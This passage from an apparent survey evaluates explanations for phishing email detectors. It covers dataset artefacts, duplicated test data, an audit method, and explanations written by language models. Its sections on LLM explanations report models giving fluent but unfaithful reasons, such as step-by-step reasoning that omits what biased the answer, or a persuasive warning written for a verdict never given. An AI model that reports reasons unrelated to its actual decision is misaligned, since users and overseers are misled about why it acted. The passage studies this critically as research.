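The researchers sensibly chose recent phishing emails to capture newer tactics, but this widened the gap in dates. *SOK* compared the wording of emails within the main collections and found little similarity, with over 97 per cent of the Enron comparisons and 91 per cent of the Nazario ones scoring below 10 per cent. This variety doesn't solve the problem either, because emails with different wording can still share a topic, such as gas trading.

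### Gas notes marked safe and dating spam marked phishing

The 18,650 emails behind Uddin and Sarker's first paper consist of 11,322 "safe" emails and 7,328 "phishing" emails. Uddin and Sarker print eight sample rows, and these five are typical:

| Text (shortened) | Label |
|---|---|
| "hpl nom for august 15, 2000 (see attached file...)" | Safe |
| "enron actuals for june 30, 2000" | Safe |
| "webcam dating is hot please no more" | Phishing |
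| "shed inches in minutes" | Phishing |
| "Could you please send the address of your agent in Saudi Arabia" | Phishing |

All three safe rows in the sample are gas-trading notes. No sender in the five phishing rows asks for a password or poses as a bank or an employer. Two of these rows look like random text, two are advertising, and the fifth, a request about Saudi Arabia, could be an ordinary business enquiry. Eight rows are too few to judge the whole collection, but they are a good reason to check it before interpreting any explanation.

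Uddin and Sarker criticise earlier researchers for using spam datasets as phishing datasets, and say they chose this collection to avoid doing so, but the sample suggests that they had the same problem. Their word scores also suggest this. The top words for the software email, "low" and "price", are a reasonable basis for recognising an advertisement, and the detector may well have used them. A simple explanation is that the collection labels advertising as phishing, and the detector learned to recognise advertising. An analyst who sees those words highlighted under the heading "phishing" could instead reach a more complicated explanation, that the detector learned to recognise offers that are too good to be true.

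### Copies on both sides of the split

Uddin and Sarker also trained a version of their detector on equal numbers of safe and phishing emails, which they got by copying randomly chosen phishing emails until each class had 11,322 rows, or 22,644 in total. They then put 70 per cent of the rows in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set.

The order of those two steps matters because a test should measure how the detector handles emails it has never processed. If the copying comes first, copies of the same email can end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector can classify the test copy correctly by memorizing the training copy.

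The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. About 4,000 of the phishing rows were copies. If no email was copied more than once, about 8,000 of the 11,322 phishing rows had an identical twin. Each twin had a 70 per cent chance of going into the training set:

8,000 / 11,322 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49

So about half of the 3,415 phishing emails in the test set were probably also in the training set.

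| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.50% | 98.48% |
| Missed phishing emails | 24 of 2,240 (1.1%) | 5 of 3,415 (0.1%) |
| False alarms | 116 of 3,351 (3.5%) | 98 of 3,379 (2.9%) |

Most of the improvement came from missing fewer phishing emails, the class that contained the copies. But memorising copies probably doesn't explain all of it. Even if the detector classified every copied email correctly, the other half of the phishing emails would have produced about 18 misses at the earlier rate, and there were only five. Extra phishing examples also make a detector more likely to label an email as phishing, which would reduce misses further. These figures can't separate the two effects, so the 98.48 per cent isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy on new mail.

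Splitting the emails first and copying only within the training set fixes this error. Removing near-duplicates also helps, because attackers send the same message to many people with small changes. The 97.5 per cent figure comes from the run without copying, so it avoids the error, but its test set has the same sources, dates and topics as the training set.

### How explanations exposed bias in a domain-name detector

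An earlier case from a related field shows how an engineer can use explanations to find such problems. Some malware contacts its operator through web domains whose names it generates by algorithm, and security companies train classifiers to distinguish these names from ordinary ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) reproduced a leading classifier with 99.86 per cent accuracy, then tried to find out what it had learned.

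The researchers first compared 20 explanation methods and kept the best five, including integrated gradients. They used these to score every character in a large number of domain names, then used a clustering algorithm to group names with similar explanations, and read through the groups. Grouping makes it practical to look for artefacts because nobody can read a million explanations one at a time, and a pattern that looks like chance in one explanation is obvious when it recurs in a thousand.

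The classifier was biased by five features of the domain name: its length, its number of dots, the prefix "www.", its ending (such as ".com"), and whether it was valid. These biases came from the training data. For example, 7.64 per cent of the ordinary names were invalid, often because they had no ending, while all the malicious names were valid.

Drichel and Meyer followed up the explanations by testing the suspected features, either changing them or leaving data out. When they added "www." to 585,907 malicious domain names that the classifiers had caught, the classifiers labelled 74 per cent of them harmless. To test the effect of a name's ending, they retrained the classifier without any names from a malware family called Mirai, which uses the endings ".online", ".tech" and ".support". The new classifier flagged all the Mirai names ending in ".online" and ".tech" but none ending in ".support",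 although the same algorithm had generated them all.

The explanations for the ".tech" names pointed to the last two letters. The training data had 2,063 malicious names ending in ".ch", the Swiss country code, and only 51 harmless ones. The classifier had apparently flagged the ".tech" names because they also end in "ch". Someone asked to explain these flags would probably have said that the rest of the name looked random. That explanation is true and sounds convincing, but it would have hidden that the classifier got the right answer by luck.

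Removing the biased features had a large cost:

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full names, original data | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Valid names only, one per registered domain | 96.9% | 4.2% |
| The same, without subdomains such as "www." | 93.1% | 7.6% |
| The same, without subdomains or endings | 89.1% | 10.5% |

Part of this loss is genuine, because the endings carry some information about which names are malicious. Drichel and Meyer accept that such features are valid signals in the data, but object that an attacker can change them freely. It is also useful to ask whether an attacker can freely change the features an email detector relies on. A company's internal project names may be a good sign that a message to that company is legitimate, but only until an attacker learns them. Enron's project names are useless in a detector sold to other companies.

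### An audit in four steps

An engineer can apply the same approach to a phishing detector. The steps below go from cheap and suggestive to expensive and convincing.

**1. Sum the attributions over many emails.** Explain several hundred emails from each class and each source, with a method that has passed the faithfulness tests on this detector. Add up the positive and negative scores for each word separately, since they would otherwise cancel. The ranking also has to balance how strong a word's effect is against how common the word is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, use this formula:

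rank score = average contribution when present × √(share of emails in which it contributes)

Each word's score is its contribution multiplied by the square root of the share of emails in which it contributes, with any share below 5 per cent counted as 5 per cent. A word that contributes 0.30 in one email out of a hundred therefore scores 0.30 × √0.05 = 0.067, and a word that contributes 0.10 in 64 out of a hundred scores 0.10 × √0.64 = 0.080. The common word ranks higher although its effect on any one email is smaller.

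**2. Words tied to a source.** Counting how often each high-ranking word occurs in each collection shows which words are tied to a source. If "verify" pushes the model towards phishing and is common in phishing emails from several collections, it is probably a real sign of phishing. But a word like "hpl", which pushes the model towards legitimate and occurs only in Enron's mail, identifies the email's source. Names, years, file names and scraps of formatting are especially suspect. This step needs a record of where each email came from, which many merged collections don't keep.

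**3. Swap those words between the classes and record the score.** Put the suspicious words into emails of the other class and take them out of emails of their own class. Each swap needs a control with ordinary words of about the same length, in case the score changes merely because someone edited the email. These are invented results for the running example and for a gas-trading note:

| Email | Change | Score before | Score after |
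|---|---|---|---|
| Invented phishing email | Add "hpl nom for april" | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Invented phishing email | Add "room list for april" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gas-trading note | Replace "hpl nom" with "room list" | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Adding the gas-trading phrase is enough to make the detector classify a phishing email as legitimate, and the detector flags a legitimate note that lacks the phrase. The control shows that the length of the added text doesn't cause the change in the phishing email's classification.

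Swapping words can also reveal that a detector may be flagging an email because it lacks the vocabulary of Enron's business mail. LIME and SHAP score the words that are in the email, so neither can highlight a missing word. On the original invented email, they would correctly give "verify your account" the highest score, but they would not show that the detector also depends on gas-trading terms.

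The changed email shows why faithfulness matters here. If an analyst asked why the detector passed it, "This is a routine notice about a full mailbox" would be a plausible answer and would probably end the enquiry. A faithful explanation would instead give "hpl" and "nom" large scores towards legitimate. That explanation is useful to the engineer because most people would find it a ridiculous reason to trust an email about a mailbox.

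**4. Test on a collection left out of training.** Researchers can retrain the detector without one of the collections, then test it on that collection. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the detector depended on features of its training sources. Both the phishing and the legitimate emails in the left-out collection must differ from the training data, or the old shortcuts may still work.

Berjawi and colleagues tested AURA on two collections kept entirely out of its training. One combines 3,000 of Nazario's phishing emails with 3,000 Enron emails, and the other combines 39,439 messages from a spam trap (an address set up to attract spam) with the same number from Enron. All the legitimate mail in both tests comes from Enron. A detector that had learned to tell Enron's business mail apart from mail in any other collection could still do very well.

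Results from left-out collections vary a lot, and published results can't replace testing the detector in question. *SOK* describes a study that trained on Nazario's and SpamAssassin's emails and tested on messages from the researchers' own server, where performance fell only from about 99 to 98 per cent. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* reports that simpler classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 points on emails written by a language model. Those emails differed from the training data in authorship as well as source, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of source artefacts alone.

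### Matched emails as a cleaner test

Another option is to write legitimate and phishing emails in pairs on the same topic. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) did this for an invented company in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, using ChatGPT and several rounds of human review. Both emails in a pair might be about a payroll adjustment or a shared document, with a similar tone. The final set has 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails on 17 workplace themes. A detector that has only learned to distinguish gas trading from dating spam should do badly on these emails.

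But matching topics doesn't remove every shortcut. Winokur and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the text. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, was 75.3 per cent accurate, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 95.9 per cent accurate. The 30 people in their study were 82.1 per cent accurate.

The random forest may have found real signs of phishing that the people overlooked, or it may have relied on the sender's address, which was included in the text it received. External senders accounted for 74 per cent of the phishing emails and 18 per cent of the legitimate ones. The forest might also have picked up patterns in the writing of the language model that helped produce the emails, a risk that Winokur and colleagues acknowledge. The set has only 146 emails, so it is more useful for testing an existing detector than for training one,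 and it would also need an audit.

### From 99 per cent accuracy to 85 false alarms

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, published by Tanveer Ahmed and Seyedali Pourmoafi in July 2026, shows that a high score on familiar data can mean little. They merged 82,255 emails from six public collections: Enron, Nazario, SpamAssassin, CEAS 2008, the mailing-list collection Ling-Spam, and a collection of "Nigerian" advance-fee letters, which promise a fortune in return for a payment. They trained on 80 per cent of the emails and tested on the rest.

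Of these emails, 42,675 carry the label "phishing". *MeAJOR Corpus* lists a total of 15,502 emails in Nazario's collection and the advance-fee letters. So at least 27,000 of the "phishing" emails, or nearly two thirds, must have come from the other collections, which researchers mostly built for work on spam. Some of that spam will be phishing, but the detector's main task was probably closer to spam filtering than to phishing detection.

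Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained DistilBERT and a much simpler model, then tested both on three sets of emails. The simpler model counts words and pairs of adjacent words, gives more weight to those that occur in few emails, and feeds the results into logistic regression.

| Test set | DistilBERT | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,451 emails from the same six collections | 99.04% | 98.59% |
| 5,000 synthetic phishing emails | 88.98% | 85.04% |
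| 275 manipulated emails | 63.64% | 64.00% |

The first row suggests that the task was easy. A model that uses almost no information about word order came within half a point of DistilBERT, so vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes. This may be because phishing has a distinctive vocabulary, or because the collections the emails came from differ in vocabulary.

The synthetic test has no legitimate emails, so it can't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every email would score 100 per cent on it.

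The third test uses 163 phishing and 112 legitimate emails that other researchers had altered to make detectors fail. DistilBERT caught 148 of the phishing emails but also flagged 85 of the legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of 76 per cent. Flagging every email would have given 59.3 per cent accuracy, and DistilBERT classified only 12 more emails correctly than that. The word-count model caught 142 phishing emails and flagged 78 legitimate ones.

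Ahmed and Pourmoafi attribute the collapse to the manipulation. But the manipulated emails also come from a collection that neither model was trained on, and the paper gives no scores for the unaltered versions. If the detector had also flagged most of the unaltered legitimate emails, the new source would be the main problem. The high false alarm rate is consistent with this, because a detector that treats anything unlike the business mail in its training data as phishing would make the same mistake. Running the 275 original emails through both models would help settle the question.

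### Two models with different explanations and similar failures

Ahmed and Pourmoafi used LIME and SHAP to compare what a word-count model and DistilBERT relied on, and found no overlap in their top features. The word-count model relied on words such as "click", "account", "http" and "thanks", while DistilBERT's scores were spread over names and context-dependent words. Attention rollout also showed DistilBERT's attention spread over special tokens and ordinary words instead of obvious phishing terms.

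The researchers conclude that the models used different evidence but were similarly vulnerable. This may be right, but the explanations only weakly support it. The researchers computed SHAP values differently for the two models, which also divide text into different units, so some of the disagreement could come from the methods. SHAP was so slow on DistilBERT that they could explain only a limited number of the manipulated emails.

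The two models seem to have had more in common than their explanations suggest, because they often misclassified the same emails. Both were wrong on 75 of the 275 emails, compared with about 36 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Some emails may be harder for any detector, but both models also learned from the same six collections and could have picked up the same artefacts through different words.

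DistilBERT relies on names of people and companies, which are among the words most likely to identify a source. Step 2 of the audit would show whether these names occur in only one collection, but the paper doesn't report this check. The paper also used a single random seed, so another training run might give different scores and different top words. The test on manipulated emails is so small that one more mistake lowers accuracy by 0.36 points, which is the whole difference between the models.

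### Using unusual explanations to find likely mistakes

An audit looks for problems in the detector as a whole. Zhang and colleagues use attributions for a related purpose, which is to pick out individual messages that a detector has probably got wrong. Their system, X-MAP, assumes that a wrong verdict tends to have unusual reasons. It has four stages:

1. Train a classifier and compute SHAP values for every message.
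2. Group words that tend to contribute together into ten topics, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation.
3. Average the topics over all correctly flagged messages to get a profile of a normal flag. Do the same for messages that the classifier correctly passed.
4. Compare each new message with the profile for its verdict. The further away it is, the more likely the verdict is wrong.

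X-MAP measures the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of shares p and q, with m as their average, it is:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. Suppose that in a normal flag, 60 per cent of the evidence comes from account requests, 30 per cent from urgency and 10 per cent from advertising. A flagged email with shares of 50, 35 and 15 per cent has a divergence of about 0.01. One with shares of 10, 10 and 80 per cent has a divergence of about 0.40, so an analyst should check it first.

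The pattern held in the main experiment, which used text messages. With logistic regression, the average divergence was 0.21 for correctly flagged messages and 0.55 for false alarms. Among messages the classifier passed, the average was 0.05 for legitimate messages and 0.12 for missed spam.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well X-MAP separates right from wrong verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version scored 0.976 on messages that logistic regression had flagged. At a setting that caught 95 per cent of the false alarms, it also set aside 9 per cent of the correct flags for review. X-MAP did worse on messages that the classifier had passed as legitimate, where methods based only on the classifier's output probability tended to do better. This weakness is serious because a missed phishing email can do more damage than a false alarm.

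X-MAP can also act as a second check after a method that sets aside uncertain verdicts. It tries to restore the verdicts that were right after all. The abstract says that it recovers up to 97 per cent of them "with moderate leakage", where leakage means restoring wrong verdicts too. The details are less encouraging:

| Classifier and version of X-MAP | Correct verdicts restored | Wrong verdicts restored |
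|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original topics | 903 (94%) | 78 (15%) |
| Naive Bayes, best recovery | 3,130 (98%) | 192 (68%) |

The version with the highest recovery rate also let through two thirds of the mistakes, so the logistic regression result is much more useful.

Zhang and colleagues tested no transformers, only logistic regression, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, which work from word counts and a few features such as message length. Their main tables cover text messages, and they report only that a set of phishing emails showed the same general pattern. Using X-MAP with DistilBERT would require computing SHAP values for every email, which is slow, and the topics might be less clear because a word's effect in a transformer depends on the words around it.

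X-MAP can also miss errors caused by corpus artefacts. It builds its profile of a normal verdict from messages that the classifier got right, including those it got right because of an artefact. If the detector correctly passes thousands of Enron emails because of words such as "hpl", those words become part of the normal profile for legitimate mail. The detector would then pass a phishing email that contains them, and X-MAP would probably miss the error because the words match that profile.

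## Explanations written by language models

Word scores are little use to most recipients, so developers have had language models write the explanations. In a translation design, a separate language model turns the detector's word scores into sentences. In a self-explaining design, the language model that gives the verdict also writes the reasons for it. Both designs produce fluent text even when the stated reason had no effect on the verdict.

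### Putting word scores into sentences

*EXPLICATE* (2025) describes a translation design for a logistic regression detector. LIME and SHAP score the detector's features, and DeepSeek v3, a large language model, writes the explanation. Sajad U P (2025), in *Explainable Transformer-Based Email Phishing Classification with Adversarial Robustness*, did something similar for DistilBERT, using LIME and a much smaller language model called Flan-T5-small. A later version of the paper, the one with the character-noise tests, describes the prompt in more detail. The explanation can depart from the real cause at four points:

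1. LIME's word scores depend on its settings and can be wrong.
2. The system keeps the ten words with the largest scores in either direction. If the verdict rested on forty words that each added a little, most of the evidence disappears here.
3. The prompt gives Flan-T5 the label, the confidence and the ten words, and tells it to relate the words to common phishing tactics such as urgency, impersonation and password theft. A tactic can therefore appear in the explanation because the prompt named it.
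4. Flan-T5 writes one or two sentences. The prompt tells it to use only the evidence provided, but the system doesn't check whether it did.

Sajad U P chose LIME over SHAP and integrated gradients partly because the top words from LIME matched "intuitive phishing indicators" and kept the prompt short. These reasons suggest that the explanations will be plausible, but not that they will be faithful. The prompt, as described, also doesn't include the email, so Flan-T5 has to write about the email based on only ten of its words.

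### One sentence for thirty different words

Sajad U P prints the explanations for six emails. Four of them show how little the word scores can contribute.

| Email | True label | Verdict and confidence | First three LIME words | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda for a meeting | Legitimate | Legitimate, 0.96 | report, agenda, discussed | Routine, no suspicious words |
| Follow-up to a conversation | Legitimate | Legitimate, 0.99 | november, update, monday | Routine, no suspicious words |
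| Subscription renewal with an attachment | Phishing | Legitimate, 0.71 | your, the, we | Routine, no suspicious words |
| Alert about a new sign-in | Legitimate | Phishing, 0.59 | your, update, security | Uses urgency tactics |

The first three emails got the same explanation: "The message appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens." No word appears in more than one of their ten-word LIME lists. All three emails were labeled "legitimate", which probably determined the explanation.

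The sentence also conflicts with the word scores it is supposed to summarise. LIME found at least one word in each email that pushed the detector towards phishing: "please" in the agenda, "best" in the follow-up, and "your" and "subscription" in the renewal notice. The sentence is also wrong about the renewal notice itself, because the attachment was the attacker's bait. The recipient would have received reassurance about a phishing email that the detector had missed.

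Sajad U P argues that the explanations show the reasoning behind the detector's mistakes, so users know when to check further. The confidence figure could help, since 0.71 and 0.59 are well below the scores of the other emails. But the system copies that figure from the detector, and the sentence about the renewal notice gives the reader no reason to check anything.

The explanation for the sign-in alert is harder to judge. The email does contain urgent language, since it tells the recipient to secure the account "immediately", but none of the ten LIME words expresses urgency. LIME may have underestimated the word's influence, or Flan-T5 may have mentioned urgency because the prompt suggested it. Deleting "immediately" and running the detector again would show whether the word affected the verdict.

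An engineer can also test the writing step separately by keeping the label and confidence, replacing the ten words with ten from an unrelated email, and running Flan-T5 again. If the sentence stays the same, it doesn't depend on the word scores. The engineer can then restore the words and reverse the label. Sajad U P's system always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt normally gives the same text, and any difference comes from the change to the prompt.

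### What the 30-person pilot measured

Sajad U P put the system online and recruited 30 volunteers through social media. The volunteers entered any email they liked and received a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. They then rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "The explanation clarified the result." | 4.34 | 0.55 |
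| "The explanation was concise and essential." | 4.22 | 0.73 |

People evidently liked the explanations. But nobody in the pilot received a verdict with no explanation or with a different kind, so the ratings can't show whether Flan-T5's sentences were better than either alternative. The pilot also didn't record whether the verdicts were right or whether participants noticed the wrong ones, so a confident explanation of a wrong verdict could have scored a 5. Sajad U P kept no email text, for privacy, so nobody can check the verdicts now.

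The reported averages of 4.34 and 4.22 also can't come from thirty whole-number ratings, which could average 4.33 or 4.37 but nothing in between. Some people may have rated more than one email. Sajad U P calls the pilot exploratory and rightly doesn't claim that its results generalise.

### When the detector writes its own reasons

A self-explaining design avoids the errors that a LIME step can introduce, and the model that writes the reasons has access to the whole email. Its reasons still need checking, because it can write a plausible reason for a verdict that depended on something else.

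In *APOLLO*, GPT-4o gives its label first and the features that explain it last. Because the model writes token by token, the label can influence the explanation but not the reverse. The prompt also requires at least three reasons, even if the model relied on only one feature.

A developer can ask for the reasoning first, and many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before any answer. That reasoning can affect the verdict but still leave out what influenced it most. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning omitted features of the prompt that had biased the model's answer. *APOLLO* likewise acknowledges that generated explanations may not reflect the model's internal processes.

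An experiment with *APOLLO* came close to testing this on phishing emails. Its developers gave GPT-4o 4,000 emails, half of them phishing, along with simulated reports from VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses with dozens of scanners. In some runs, the reports were deliberately wrong.

| Information about the link | Accuracy | Phishing emails caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 98.5% |
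| Scanners found nothing either way | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Correct report, mildest version | 99.9% | 100% |
| False report, mildest version | 44.9% | 89.8% |

In the mildest false report, six scanners rated a genuine email's link malicious. The published rates imply that GPT-4o flagged nearly all 2,000 genuine emails when given this report, compared with about 74 when it had no information about the link. The false report is therefore the known cause of most of those flags.

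A faithful explanation of one of these flags would have mentioned the scanners, which supplied the decisive evidence, and not only the greeting or the tone. *APOLLO* extracted only the labels and probabilities from this experiment, so it doesn't report GPT-4o's reasons. Reading a few hundred of GPT-4o's explanations would be a good test of whether they are faithful.

### A warning with a prescribed reason

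The warnings in *APOLLO* describe the most relevant feature, the danger and the possible consequences in at most 50 words. The developers can also choose the feature themselves by starting the warning prompt with "Consider that the previous email is suspicious because" and adding a reason. They admit that this might make the model invent things, but they needed to choose the features to compare warnings about those that earlier studies had examined.

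*APOLLO*'s developers had GPT-4 Turbo write four phishing warnings and tested them on 20 people. One warning was for a genuine Facebook email, which *APOLLO* had correctly classified. The developers made the system write a warning anyway, based on a harmless feature. The warning claimed that a link labelled "protect your account" led to a different, suspicious website.

Participants rated this false warning 4.75 out of 5 for understandability, the same as one of the warnings about a phishing email. They rated their trust in it at 3.8, compared with 4.05 to 4.25 for the other three. About 62 per cent thought it meant they should stay off the website, compared with 76 per cent for each of the others.

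The lower trust score may show people recognising a false alarm, as the developers suggest, but they found no statistically significant difference between the four warnings, and each warning came with a different email. The result is clearer evidence that a model can write a persuasive reason for a verdict it never gave. Participants only answered questions about screenshots, so the study didn't measure whether they would have clicked.

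### Comparing word influences with CC-SHAP

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Shova Kuikel, Aritran Piplai and Palvi Aggarwal tried to measure how closely a model's stated reasons match its verdict, since the reasons alone can't show this. They adapted CC-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank that compares how much each word of the email influences the verdict with how much it influences the written explanation.

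The software estimates the Shapley value of each token j from random sets of the email's tokens, with a padding token in place of every other token:

φⱼ = (1/N) Σ [ P(s with j) − P(s) ]

Here s is one of N random sets that don't contain j, and P is the model's output probability. The software then divides each result by the total size of all the results, so that long and short emails are comparable:

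cⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

It does this once for the verdict and once for the explanation, which gives two lists of influences, p and e. CC-SHAP is 1 minus the cosine distance between them, which is the same as their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = Σ pⱼeⱼ / ( √Σ pⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ² )

The score is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose a language model flags the invented email, and its verdict depends on the three units in proportion to their Shapley values calculated earlier. The table compares that verdict with two possible explanations, whose numbers are invented.

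| | "Verify your account" | "Today" | "IT Help Desk" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the verdict | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Influence on explanation A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Influence on explanation B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Explanation A depends on nearly the same words as the verdict, while explanation B depends mostly on the signature.

Kuikel and colleagues computed CC-SHAP for three language models on 20 phishing emails from Nazario's collection and 20 legitimate emails from Enron. They used the original models, without fine-tuning on phishing.

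| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.966 | 0.978 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.955 | 0.974 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.123 | 0.192 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models had much higher CC-SHAP scores, but they missed most of the phishing emails. Llama 7B caught eight of the 20 and Llama 8B caught six, while Wizard 7B caught 16. Kuikel and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and there is no obvious reason why a model could not have both. The models also differ in training. The Llama versions appear to be base models, which only continue a text, while Wizard's developers trained it to follow instructions.

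### Why a high score can accompany a false reason

CC-SHAP compares which words influence the model's prediction with which words influence its explanation, but doesn't check whether the explanation is accurate. Explanation A in the example could read "This email asks you to verify your account", which is true, or "This email asks for your bank details", which is false. The words "verify your account" might lead a model to write either sentence, so both could score 0.98.

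Kuikel and colleagues give the example of a fake security survey that claims to come from Chase Bank. Llama 7B classified it as legitimate, with a CC-SHAP score of 0.991. Its explanation was that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line and that the link led to a secure website. A matching name proves nothing, because an attacker can type any name, and the model had no way to check the link. Wizard 7B classified the email as phishing, but its CC-SHAP score was only 0.285.

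A model can also get a high score if the same irrelevant words influence both its verdict and its explanation. Suppose a model classifies an email as legitimate because of the gas-trading term "hpl" and then writes "This looks like routine business mail" because of the same term. The influences match, but the explanation doesn't mention that the verdict depended on a corpus artefact.

A low CC-SHAP score is weak evidence against an explanation too. If a model flags the invented email because of "verify your account", it might truthfully write "The request to verify your account mattered more than the deadline or the signature." That sentence mentions the deadline and the signature, so they would influence it even though they hardly influenced the verdict, and CC-SHAP would give an accurate explanation a lower score.

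Kuikel and colleagues don't report a control, which would make the scores easier to interpret. For example, an engineer could ask the same model to translate the email into French and compare the word influences on the translation with those on the verdict. If that comparison also gave 0.95, the Llama scores would reflect how the model responds to any email and would reveal little about its explanations.

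### Checking claims against recorded evidence

Hakim and colleagues use a language model more cautiously. Their detector scores an email by its resemblance to known phishing emails, and by rules about the sender, the links and the wording. Only after it has fixed the verdict does a language model receive the email, with personal details removed, and the recorded evidence. It writes three to five short claims, each tagged with a topic such as the sender or urgency. A separate checker then compares the claims with the evidence:

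- A similarity figure must match a recorded one to within 0.01.
- A named type of attack must be one whose conditions the email fully meets.
- A claim about the sender or a link must agree with the result of the relevant rule.
- A quoted phrase must occur in the email.

A keyword checker is much easier to pass than an evidence-based one because it looks for suitable words in the claim. "94 per cent similar to a known attack" can pass even if the number is invented. Hakim and colleagues tested both kinds on 30 plausible but wrong explanations. The keyword checker accepted five, all of them false claims about similarity. The evidence-based checker rejected all 30 and accepted all nine correct explanations in the test. The improvement was therefore limited to similarity claims, and the researchers wrote the wrong explanations themselves.

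The researchers also audited explanations the system had generated for real test emails. One of them labelled each sentence as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, impossible to verify, or not a claim. Under criteria recorded in advance, they would call the explanations "largely grounded" only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of supported sentences was at least 80 per cent, and "rarely wrong" only if the upper end for contradicted sentences was at most 10 per cent.

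| | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| All 260 sentences, as labelled | 69.2% (61.5 to 76.5) | 28.8% (21.6 to 36.1) |
| All 260 sentences, after correcting checkable labels | 92.7% (88.9 to 96.0) | 6.2% (3.1 to 9.7) |

The first row fails both criteria. But Hakim and colleagues noticed that 213 of the 260 sentences restated an item in the evidence, such as whether the sender's domain had a certain record. Software can check these sentences without any judgement. It found 212 of them true, but the annotator had marked 60 of those as contradicted. Most of these 60 sentences correctly stated that a record was present. Replacing the annotator's labels with the software's results gives the second row.

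This is a convincing argument that the original rates reflect annotation error more than bad explanations. The corrected figures would have met both criteria, but Hakim and colleagues report the criteria as not met because they made the correction after the audit. That is the right decision, since it would be easy to look for mistakes only in labels that make a system look bad.

The correction also doesn't help with the other 47 sentences, which needed human judgement. The annotator marked only 61.7 per cent of them as supported, and the published totals suggest about 15 were contradicted, mostly claims about urgency and types of attack. These claims are more useful to a recipient than a statement that a domain record exists. But if the annotator was wrong about so many easy sentences, the labels for the difficult ones aren't reliable either. Hakim and colleagues say a second annotator would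 strengthen the audit more than any other change.

The annotator rated 96 of 119 explanations as helpful despite having marked more than a quarter of the 260 sentences as contradicted, so helpfulness ratings evidently don't substitute for checking the claims.

### True of the email or true of the detector

One explanation from the audit wrongly stated that the detector's urgency rule had found the word "urgent". The word appeared only in the email's subject line, and the rule reads only the body. The mistake is easy to miss, since the email does contain the word. Hakim and colleagues' checker caught it because it had a record of what each rule had found.

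A claim can match the record without being a reason for the verdict. The system matches each email against formal definitions of attack types, and the explanation can name the types that fit, but these matches never affect the verdict. "This email fits the pattern of credential theft" could therefore be correct and pass the checker without explaining why the detector flagged the email. The individual signs behind the match may have affected the score, but the explanation would have to name those signs.

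Neither DistilBERT nor a chatbot-style language model keeps a readable record of the evidence it used. An engineer can still test a written reason much as they would test a word score, by editing the email so that the reason no longer applies. The invented email scores 0.95, and the only new score in this table is the one for the added name.

| Stated reason | True of the email? | Edit | New score |
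|---|---|---|---|
| It asks you to verify your account | Yes | Delete the request | 0.40 |
| It claims to come from the IT help desk | Yes | Delete the signature | 0.80 |
| It doesn't address you by name | Yes | Add "Dear Anna" | 0.94 |
| It asks for your password | No | None possible | |

The first three reasons are true of the email, and a security trainer would probably accept any of them. But the missing name had almost no effect on the detector's output, so citing it would describe a common sign of phishing rather than why the detector flagged this email.

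As with single words, the test can understate how much a reason mattered when the email contains several strong warning signs. A self-explaining model also needs to be run on the unedited email several times first, because its output can vary even when the email doesn't change. When *APOLLO* classified the same 4,000 emails five times, the number of correct verdicts stayed between 3,890 and 3,909, but the stated probabilities were significantly lower in one of the five runs. A small fall in the probability after an edit could therefore be due to chance.

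## Detectors that must base the verdict on evidence they show

All the explanations described so far need testing, because the detector could have used different evidence from what the explanation shows. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building a detector that can use only the evidence it shows.

The best-known argument for this approach is Rudin (2019), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation added afterwards is in effect a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first model perfectly, nobody would need the first model, so it must be wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. Rudin recommends models people can read directly. She also disputes that such models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as a person's age.

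This argument applies only partly to phishing emails. The age of a linked domain is a meaningful feature, but in the AURA experiment, text alone was far better for detecting phishing than links alone. Nobody has a simple, readable model of language, so a developer who wants to use the wording may have to accept lower accuracy or keep a neural network somewhere in the detector. If the developer keeps the network, critics can object that the opaque step has only moved to another part of the detector.

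### Choosing a sentence and judging only that

Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AI2TALE*, divide the detector into a selector, which reads the whole email, and a classifier, which receives only what the selector picks. Both are small neural networks, not transformers, though the same design could use transformers. It processes an email in five steps:

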